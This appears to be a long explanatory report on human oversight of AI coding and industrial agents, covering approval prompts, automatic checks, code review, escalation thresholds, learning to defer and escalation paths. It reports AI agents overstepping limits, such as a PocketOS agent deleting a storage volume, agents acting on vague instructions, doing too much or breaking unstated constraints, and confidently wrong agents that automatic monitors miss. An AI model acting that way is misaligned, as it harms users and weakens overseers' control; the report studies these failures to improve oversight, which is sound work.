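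This matters because the systems may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. Suppose they flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions is about 6 harmful sessions, and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions is about 10, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have used auto mode for different work.

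The experiment still gives good reason to think that frequent prompts are a poor defence against a rare dangerous command, but it is much weaker support for dropping human approval where requests are few and the stakes are high. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. For everyday coding, the industry is moving away from prompts. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

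### Adding a second reviewer

After its December outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to production systems. A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two people each stop 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and their errors are independent. Both would miss about 75 per cent of the commands (0.864 × 0.864), so together they would stop about 25 per cent. It would take 16 such reviewers to match the automatic check, which stops 89 per cent.

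A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to miss the same dangerous commands. For example, if one dangerous command in five looks alarming, and each reviewer stops 60 per cent of those but only 2 per cent of the rest, each stops 13.6 per cent overall. Together they stop 84 per cent of the alarming commands and about 4 per cent of the others, or 20 per cent of all dangerous commands. The combined figure would stay at 13.6 per cent if they stopped exactly the same commands, and would rise to 27 per cent if they never stopped the same one, perhaps because one knows databases and the other networks.

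Each reviewer may also be less careful because the other is there. If both their rates fall to 7 per cent, the pair stops 13.5 per cent, slightly fewer than one reviewer did alone.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers and the automatic check missed some of the same commands. If their errors had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They refused 6, probably because some commands were hard for both to catch. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Amazon's reviewers may do far better than these figures suggest, because they examine one production change with time to think, while the testers were halfway through a coding session.

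### Plans and single steps

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people check plans more closely. Plans may also be wrong more often.

The rejection rate doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Let *w* be the share of plans that deserve rejection, *c* the share of those that people reject, and *f* the share of good plans that they reject anyway. The rejection rate is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*. If *f* is 5 per cent, a rejection rate of 39 per cent could mean that half the plans are bad and people catch 73 per cent of them, or that 85 per cent are bad and people catch fewer than half.

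There is some support for each explanation. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives while the developer is still thinking about the task, so developers have more to judge and more reason to judge it. The most common faults of coding agents are also ones a plan reveals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. About 65 per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent said that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

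Rejecting a plan may also be part of drafting it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described going back and forth with the agent over a plan, questioning its choices and asking for more detail. If the software counts "yes, but use one class instead of two" as a rejection, the 39 per cent includes many plans that were nearly right. Researchers could test how well people read plans by planting a serious flaw in one, as Anthropic did with the command.

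Approving a plan works best against mistakes about the goal, because the person can correct them before the agent builds on them. It works less well against mistakes in carrying out the plan. In the aerospace trial, a plan to convert the loads and run the verified tool would have looked sound even if the agent's script then left out the correction factor of 1.04. An agent may also depart from its plan. A team could therefore approve the plan, require separate approval for the few steps that nobody can undo, and review the rest afterward.

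### How developers review finished work

Review and approval protect against different problems. Someone who reviews code carefully may find every bug in it without learning that the agent read a file of passwords along the way. People who are careful about one aren't necessarily careful about the other. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, but 61 per cent of them often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67 per cent among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

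Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of the code line by line, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But 70 per cent of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved most types of action without close review more often than others did. Wu and colleagues relied on volunteers' own reports, so this last finding is a cause for concern but doesn't reliably measure practice in safety-critical engineering.

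The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 described how they keep control in more detail. The researchers identified four forms of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions, for example a list of things it may never delete.
- They then work out a plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces.
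- They can watch the agent as it works and interrupt it, though they rarely did.
- Finally, they review the result, which was the form they discussed most.

Reviewing an agent's code took more effort than the developers expected, because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out where to change a font size. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to read everything again. One developer still read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked, but most of the others had found shortcuts.

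Some engineers assumed that if the plan was good, the agent had followed it and the code was good too. This saves a lot of reading, but it leaves the code itself unchecked.

Others took the code to be correct if it passed its tests. This is reasonable when the tests cover what the customer needs, but several developers had the agent write the tests as well, and an agent that misunderstands a requirement can build the same mistake into both. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code altogether. Outside software, engineers often have no equivalent tests. For example, a stress analysis can run to completion even if somebody fixed the bracket in the wrong place.

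A third shortcut was to skim the changes, summaries or reasoning for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a needless function, but it is a poor way to find a plausible number in the wrong unit.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". This shortcut is the most worrying, because developers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with human reviewers, agreement is weaker evidence that the work is correct if the two tend to make the same errors, which is likely when their models learned from similar data.

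Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easy to check at the end. People who supervise agents for hours at a time may need other methods.

### When the volume of work doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review across a whole company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, and merging it adds the changes to the shared version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

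The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Human review didn't keep up with the company's total volume of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

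Other software data are mixed on how much attention people give to pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all types of pull request. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans.

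These findings can all be true, because AI-authored work can get more attention than other work even while attention to all work is falling. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, while the share of all pull requests with any human comment was falling.

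Despite the thinner review, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change declined slightly.

The merge rate is a weak measure of quality here, because the company had changed the review that decides what gets merged. The revert rate is more useful. If lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product immediately, engineers would have had to undo them, and the revert rate should have risen. The researchers also found that authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-authored change. Together, these results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

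Reverts can't show that quality stayed the same. An engineer reverts a change only after noticing a problem and tracing it to that change, and a company whose people read less code may notice fewer problems. Engineers also fix many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Code that works but is hard to understand may cause no reverts for years.

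The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and later has to undo 2 per cent of them, it has 20 failures. At 3.1 times the volume and the same rate, it has 62, so customers experience more failures.

The revert rate may have stayed flat because the human reviews that disappeared had been catching few serious faults, because the automatic reviewers caught those faults instead, or because the faults are still in the code. A company could start to find out by having experienced engineers closely inspect a random sample of merged changes, some with human review and some without, and count the unreported defects.

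## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent that escalates too often produces the stream of prompts that developers already click through, while one that escalates too rarely ends up guessing. Much depends on what triggers the stop. Five triggers are worth distinguishing because they catch different mistakes.

| Trigger | Example at the pump | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
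| Fixed rule | The agent wants a third inspection in one week | Every case that fits the rule | Harm from an action the rule allows |
| Low confidence | The agent puts the chance of a worn bearing at 55 per cent | Cases the agent finds difficult | Mistakes the agent makes with confidence |
| Missing information | The repair history doesn't show which bearing the crew last fitted | Gaps the agent notices | Gaps the agent fills with a plausible guess |
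| Conflicting instructions | The manual calls for an inspection, but a supervisor's note forbids any before the shutdown | Contradictions in what the agent reads | Instructions that agree but are out of date |
| Repeated failure | Three attempts to read a sensor have failed | An agent stuck in a loop | A harmful first attempt that works |

A fixed rule works even if the agent notices nothing wrong, as long as software outside the agent enforces it. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the case. At PocketOS, a rule requiring a person to approve every deletion of a storage volume would have stopped the agent. A limit on failed attempts would not have, because the deletion worked the first time. An outdated wiki page, like the one in Amazon's retail incident, triggers no rule unless the agent also reads something that contradicts it.

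### How much doubt is enough

A low-confidence trigger needs a threshold. Suppose the pump agent has to decide whether a rise in vibration calls for an inspection this week, and it can ask a vibration specialist. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets the decision wrong and *q* the chance that the specialist would get the same case wrong. A wrong decision costs *L*, and asking costs *c*, which covers the specialist's time and the delay.

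If the agent decides alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected loss is *qL* + *c*. Asking is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* > *qL* + *c*, and dividing by *L* gives the rule:

*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

| Situation | *L* | *c* | *q* | Escalate when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested specialist, no standby pump | €40,000 | €200 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Tired specialist, no standby pump | €40,000 | €200 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
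| Rested specialist, standby pump ready | €2,000 | €200 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the agent has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong and there is no standby pump, deciding alone has an expected loss of €3,200. Asking the specialist when she is rested lowers the loss to €1,000, but asking when she is tired raises it to €4,200, so the plant would then do better if the agent decided alone. The formula treats each case separately, so it leaves out the possibility that a low threshold for asking tires the specialist by sending her more cases.

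When the stakes are high, the person's error rate affects the threshold much more than the price of her time does. Doubling the cost of asking in the first row raises the threshold only from 0.025 to 0.03. With a standby pump, most of the threshold comes from the cost of asking.

The most important assumption is that *p* is calibrated. If the agent reports a 2 per cent chance of error for a group of cases but gets 10 per cent of them wrong, it will handle them all itself when it should have sent them all to a rested specialist. The formula also assumes that the specialist judges each case independently. If she tends to accept whatever the agent suggests, her *q* approaches the agent's *p*, and no question is worth asking.

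The assumption that both kinds of error cost the same is also false for most pumps. Suppose a missed fault costs €40,000, a needless inspection €1,000 and a question €200. If the agent plans to do nothing and there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault, the expected loss is €2,000, so it should ask. If it plans to order an inspection and there is a 5 per cent chance that the bearing is healthy, the expected loss is only €50, so it should go ahead without asking. A team should therefore compare the expected loss from the agent's planned action with the cost of asking, instead of using one threshold for every action.

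For longer tasks, the team has to decide whether *p* is the chance of an error in one step or in the whole task. A coding agent that makes 30 changes, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, stays below a 2.5 per cent threshold at every change, but the chance of at least one error in the whole task is about 26 per cent. If one error is enough to cause the loss, the threshold should apply to the whole task.

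### From rejecting a case to deferring to a person

The idea goes back to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" when it is below *c*, and otherwise declines. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when one of the two answers has a probability above 80 per cent. Learning which side of each threshold a case falls on is easier than learning the exact probability, and the rule requires only the former.

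Chow's rule omits *q*, the specialist's chance of error. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats the rule as the special case in which whoever receives the rejected input is always right. Under Chow's rule, the threshold for the pump without a standby would be 0.005, so an agent with a 1 per cent chance of error would pass the case to a specialist who is twice as likely to get it wrong.

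Learning to defer is a way of training a model without assuming that the expert is always right. Developers use past cases that include both the correct answer and a particular person's decision, and the model learns both to answer and to judge when that person would do better. Suppose the agent misdiagnoses 30 per cent of misaligned shafts and 5 per cent of worn bearings, while the specialist misdiagnoses 35 per cent of the shafts and 1 per cent of the bearings. An agent that defers based only on its own uncertainty will send her the shafts first, whereas one that has learned to defer will send her the bearings, because she diagnoses those more accurately than it does.

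Researchers have since made the rule more realistic. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 result to people whose reliability changes over time. The same case might then go to the specialist in the morning but stay with the agent late in a night shift. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that when several experts are available, the model should decide alone if it is at least as likely to be right as the best of them, and otherwise defer to that expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for consulting each expert, which plays the same role as *c*.

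When asking for help costs money, the best person to ask depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the operator on shift is wrong 6 per cent of the time and charges €20, while a specialist is wrong 2 per cent of the time and charges €200. The agent should choose the person with the lower *q* + *c*/*L*, where *q* is the person's error rate, *c* is the fee and *L* is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs €40,000, the total is 0.0605 for the operator and 0.025 for the specialist, so the agent should ask the specialist. If a mistake costs €2,000, the total is 0.07 for the operator and 0.12 for the specialist, so the agent should ask the operator.

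Finding the numbers is harder than doing the calculation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's error rate is below 2.5 per cent, a plant would need about 119 decisions in a row without a mistake, by the same calculation as in the aerospace trial. If vibration rises on ten occasions a year at one pump, this takes about twelve years. The plant can pool data from other pumps, but then it has to assume that the pumps are similar.

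The specialist's error rate is even harder to estimate. She sees mostly difficult cases, so her record on those may not show how she would do on the rest. Often nobody finds out who was right. If the crew replaces a bearing that looks worn, the plant never learns whether it would have lasted until the next shutdown. Learning to defer needs these data, so it suits work with quick, reliable outcomes better than rare faults.

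*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the drawbacks of asking into the interruption, the wait while work stops, and users' loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. It studies these drawbacks and the value of questions separately, and leaves combining the two to future work.

### Why Claude Code stops, and why people interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides evidence that this theory lacks about what agents do in daily use, though only for Anthropic's own models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, they could see only individual tool calls, and they sampled 998,481 of them. Because of privacy limits, the model Claude classified the data.

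The analysis of why agents stop and why users interrupt them used 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions from Claude Code. A turn runs from the user's message to the point where the agent stops. The most common reasons were these.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
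| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent stops mostly because it lacks information or because a choice belongs to the user. Doubt about its own conclusions is not a common reason, though it may prompt some of the choices it offers. A later study by Anthropic found that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, which is consistent with an agent that stops mainly to ask for direction. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or a correction. The agent presumably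 should have asked first in some of those cases.

As people gained experience, they more often let the agent run without any manual approval, from roughly 20 per cent of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to above 40 per cent by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

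That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures also fit less flattering ones. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, but once approvals are turned off, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people watched no more closely. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

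The finding that Claude asks "twice as often" can refer to either of two comparisons that Anthropic makes. The body of the study reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The summary, which Kostov reposted on a professional forum in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, puts the second comparison at 16.4 per cent of turns against 7.1 per cent. Neither claim covers tasks in general or shows that the questions were good ones. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may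 affect how often it stops.

Only 0.8 per cent of actions on the public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate an agent that takes 125 actions a day would on average take one irreversible action daily. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long software jobs with many small edits, so the share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could be much higher than 0.8 per cent.

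About 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person. That share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

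Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both trends fit the conclusion, but Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic has an interest in people delegating more.

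The study covers one provider over a few months, before Claude Code had its automatic check on risky actions. The researchers couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Software engineering made up nearly half the API calls and almost all the Claude Code sessions. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review. It adds that people may not move from approval to monitoring in the same way where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

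### Do agents ask when something is missing?

Usage data can't show which questions an agent should have asked but didn't. To find them, researchers take a task that an agent can do, remove part of the instructions or make it vague, and observe what the agent does.

Some agents ask questions far more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came, on average, 43 per cent of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Sonnet, which is late if the earlier steps depended on the answer.

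How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and coding tool on 69 kinds of software operation, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each operation came in 32 wordings, from fully explicit to very vague, and the agents ran without approval prompts. They asked a question in between 1.7 and 44.5 per cent of runs. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own tool, Codex, but in only 10.5 per cent in another tool, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking an explicit option, though they didn't test this separately.

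They also varied what the instruction left out. Agents asked more often when it was less clear which object they should act on, as in a request to delete "the old one" when there are four candidates. But the amount of damage a mistake could do made little difference. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the operation was contained and in 64.0 per cent when it touched a shared or live system. In the threshold formula, a larger *L* lowers the threshold, so an agent that weighed the stakes would have asked noticeably more. However, the experiment compared only two levels of damage, conveyed by the wording, and a stronger warning might have had more effect.

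Agents often guessed wrong when the instruction was vague. When it named the target exactly, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, meaning the agent did what was intended and nothing more. With the vaguest targets, the figure was 8.6 per cent. Depending on the combination, agents changed the wrong thing or did too much in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, or 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract mistakenly applies the higher range to all runs.) Two of the three models were small, and the tasks were simplified versions of real operations, so these rates don't predict how often a company's agents will cause damage.

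Agents do even worse with rules that nobody has told them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four tools on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. In some runs, it removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints, such as which files the agent may open. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without breaking a constraint. With full instructions, 76.5 per cent of runs succeeded. Without the goal, success fell to 12.5 per cent, mostly because agents didn't finish. Without the constraints, agents finished as often as with full instructions, but no run succeeded because every finished run broke a constraint.

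It is partly unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never saw, but that makes little difference to the people who have to live with the result. Nothing in the instructions shows that a rule is missing, and agents rarely asked. Judging from Huang and colleagues' figures, they asked a question in somewhere between 5 and 11 per cent of the runs with missing constraints. The test tasks came from software and data work, but by analogy, an agent at a plant may well ask which bearing a pump has and is much less likely to ask whether there is some reason not to open the pump's casing this week.

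Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results under full instructions. They estimated that answers would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every question leads to complete information.

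Pu and colleagues used a language model to play the user and answer agents' questions, and it was given the information they had removed from the tasks. Scores are the percentage of tasks a model solved at least once in three attempts. In one set of tool-use tasks, chosen so that the strongest models could solve them all, removing two pieces of information cut Claude Opus 4.5's score from 100 to 38.7 per cent. Adding a tool for asking the user questions raised it to 80.6 per cent. The same tool raised GPT-5.2's score from 40.3 to 77.4 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 38.7 to 66.1 per cent. Asking therefore recovers much of the performance lost to missing information, at least when the user knows the answer and replies at once.

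An agent can ask too many questions. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked more than the gains justified, while the Gemini models asked too little. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which clarifying questions users can answer in software tasks, and warns that unnecessary ones waste users' effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant material, which can cancel out the benefit of asking. An engineer who writes a vague request may not know the missing detail either. In the formula, *q* is the chance that the job still goes wrong after the answer, so an uninformative answer leaves *q* close to *p*.

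### An agent that is confidently wrong

Pu and colleagues noticed that vague details can be harder for an agent than missing ones. If an instruction omits the file altogether, the agent may notice and ask, but if it mentions only "the file", the agent often picks one and continues confidently. Because the agent is confident, a rule to escalate on low confidence won't make it ask, however carefully the team has set the threshold.

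Suppose an agent diagnoses 1,000 rises in vibration across a group of similar pumps. It reports a 1 per cent chance of error for 900 of them but gets 45 of those, or 5 per cent, wrong. If the agent refers a diagnosis to a specialist when the chance of error is above 2.5 per cent, she should see all 900, but she sees none. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 per cent would send her all 900, including the 855 correct diagnoses, because the agent reports the same chance of error for each.

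The other triggers still work if they don't rely on the agent's judgement. A loose sensor that looks to the agent like a worn bearing is a good test:

- Software can compare two sensors on the same bearing and send the case to the specialist if they disagree by more than a set amount. This fails if both sensors sit on the same loose bracket.
- A form can refuse a diagnosis that lacks a recent reading from the second sensor, so that the agent doesn't have to notice the gap itself.
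- A fixed rule still sends any change of speed to the operator.
- A counter can stop the agent after two inspections that found a healthy bearing, provided that the crew records the result. The plant pays for two wasted visits first.

Software teams can place similar stops outside the agent. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system intercept risky operations, such as mass deletions, and block them or require outside confirmation. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode is another such stop. It can stop an action even when the agent is confident, but it is also a model and misses some dangerous commands.

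A plant can also send every twentieth case to the specialist, however confident the agent is. That makes 45 checks among the 900 confident cases. If the agent's true error rate on those cases is 5 per cent, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 90 per cent. A single mistake doesn't prove that the agent is overconfident, because the chance would still be about 36 per cent if the true rate were 1 per cent. The checks measure the agent's error rate, but at 5 per cent they would catch only about two of the 45 mistakes expected in the 900 cases.

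The hardest case is an agent that is confident nothing is wrong. If it decides that a rise in vibration is harmless, it orders no inspection and proposes no change of speed, so rules triggered by its actions or by failed attempts never apply. A conventional vibration alarm still alerts the operator regardless of the agent's conclusion, but only once the bearing is bad enough to set it off.

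## Getting the question to a person who can act

An agent that stops at the right moment still needs an answer from someone who is awake, understands the problem, and has the authority and access to act on it. An escalation path specifies in advance whom the agent contacts, what it sends, how long it waits, and what happens if no one answers.

### An escalation path for the pump

Suppose that at 2 a.m., with the process at full load, the pump agent detects vibration climbing quickly. It estimates that the bearing could fail within an hour. The plant has no standby pump. The crew can cut the chemical feed so that the process needs less cooling water, but this takes 25 minutes to have its full effect.

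These figures determine how long the agent can wait:

longest wait = time until harm − time the remedy takes − safety margin

With a margin of 10 minutes, the longest wait is 60 − 25 − 10 = 25 minutes, so the escalation path can take no longer than that.

| Minute | Who gets the question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator on shift, by a sound and a message on the control-room screen | Can change the feed at once |
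| 8 | Shift supervisor, by phone | Can act in the operator's place |
| 16 | Process engineer on call, by phone | Can decide from home and direct the crew |
| 25 | Nobody: the conventional control system starts to cut the feed | The plant's engineers approved this default in advance |

The vibration specialist knows the most about bearings, but she isn't on this list because she can't change the feed. The operator can phone her. When two sensors disagree and the plant has all day to find out why, the agent should ask her first.

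The escalation timer should stop only when someone makes a decision or explicitly takes over the case. If opening the message stopped it, an operator who glanced at the message and then turned to another alarm would end the search for help.

Suppose each of the three people answers in time 90 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss one escalation in 1,000. But if the phone network is down, or the whole crew is out at a fire, 1 per cent of the time, about 11 escalations in 1,000 go unanswered in time. A fourth person to call would barely improve that figure, but a radio that doesn't depend on the phone network might.

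The message has to let a person who has just woken up make a decision. For the pump it might read:

> Vibration at the drive-end bearing has doubled in 20 minutes, and both sensors show it. The bearing could fail within an hour, which would stop the cooling water. Should we cut the feed now? Cutting it would cost about €5,000 in lost production. I haven't changed anything. I don't know which bearing the crew fitted in March. If nobody answers by 2:25, the control system will start cutting the feed. I've attached the vibration curve.

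The message contains the evidence, the decision needed, the downside of acting, what the agent has and hasn't done, what it doesn't know, the deadline, and what happens by default if no one replies in time. "Abnormal vibration, please advise" would leave the operator to find all of this out herself.

Different recipients also need different facts. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues describe this problem in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer systems and pass difficult cases up through several levels. Two analysts can read the same data differently, and analysts and plant engineers each know things the others don't. The paper argues that simple hand-offs often fail for this reason, and that agents should translate between the groups. It is a design proposal and doesn't test whether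 agents can do this. The pump's operator knows how much cooling the process needs tonight, and the specialist knows what the curve means, so a message to either should include what that person doesn't know.

### When nobody answers

Doing nothing is a good default for many software tasks. If a coding agent waits until morning for permission to delete an old branch, the team loses a few hours. At the pump, doing nothing leaves a failing bearing running at full speed, but slowing or stopping the pump would take away cooling that the process needs at full load. Cutting the feed is safer because it reduces the need for cooling water before the supply fails. When the process is idle, slowing the pump would be enough, so the default has to depend on the state of the plant.

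The agent can't treat the operator's silence as approval, because she may not have seen the message. Engineers authorize the default action for an unanswered message when they choose it beforehand, and a conventional control sequence they have tested should carry it out.

The default also costs money. If losing cooling would cost €200,000, a €5,000 cut is worth making whenever the chance of failure within the hour is above 2.5 per cent. But if the agent is usually wrong, the crew will lose production on many nights for no reason, and someone will probably switch the default off.

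*The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026), by the co-founder of a firm that sells software to manufacturers, proposes three zones for plant agents. The agent proceeds with routine actions, "holds briefly" for quick confirmation of moderately risky ones, and escalates the riskiest for review before anything happens. The design leaves open whether the agent acts if the confirmation never comes, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

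Panigrahi also recommends tracking how long people take to resolve escalated cases, to see whether they are considering each case or just clearing a queue. But a fall from ten minutes to one could mean either that the messages have improved or that people have stopped reading them.

### How long a busy engineer takes to answer

A time limit is useful only if the person can usually meet it. Suppose one engineer answers questions from several agents and takes an average of 6 minutes on each, so she can answer 10 an hour. Let μ be this rate, λ the number of questions that arrive per hour, and *W* the mean time from a question's arrival to its answer.

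On average, λ*W* questions are already with the engineer when a new one arrives. The new question has to wait for those and then for its own answer, at 1/μ hours each. So *W* = (λ*W* + 1)/μ, which rearranges to:

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

| Questions per hour | Share of the engineer's time | Mean response time | Answers that take over 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 12% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 43% |
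| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 66% |

Going from 8 questions an hour to 9 doubles the wait, although the engineer still has a tenth of her time free. Questions arrive unevenly, and someone who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up after several arrive at once.

The formula assumes that one engineer answers questions in the order they arrive. Questions arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and answer times follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a question and that the engineer works at the same rate all day.

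In real plants, the assumption that questions arrive independently fails when it matters most, because one fault can raise many questions at once. If ten arrive together, the engineer needs an hour on average to answer them all, even if the rest of the shift is quiet. Answering urgent questions first shortens their wait but makes the others wait longer. At 9 questions an hour, a second engineer working from the same queue would cut the mean response time from 60 minutes to about 7.5, so hiring someone can reduce delays more than changing the order in which questions are answered.

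### What process plants learned from alarms

Chemical plants and refineries had this problem decades ago. Engineers had a reason to install few alarms when each one required wiring a lamp into a panel. Computer control made new alarms almost free, and operators ended up with far more than they could handle.

The remedy is alarm rationalisation. A team goes through every alarm and asks what has gone wrong when it sounds, what the operator should do, how long she has and what happens if she does nothing. If there is nothing for her to do, the team removes the alarm or logs the event instead. The team then prioritises the remaining alarms by how bad the consequences are and how soon the operator must act.

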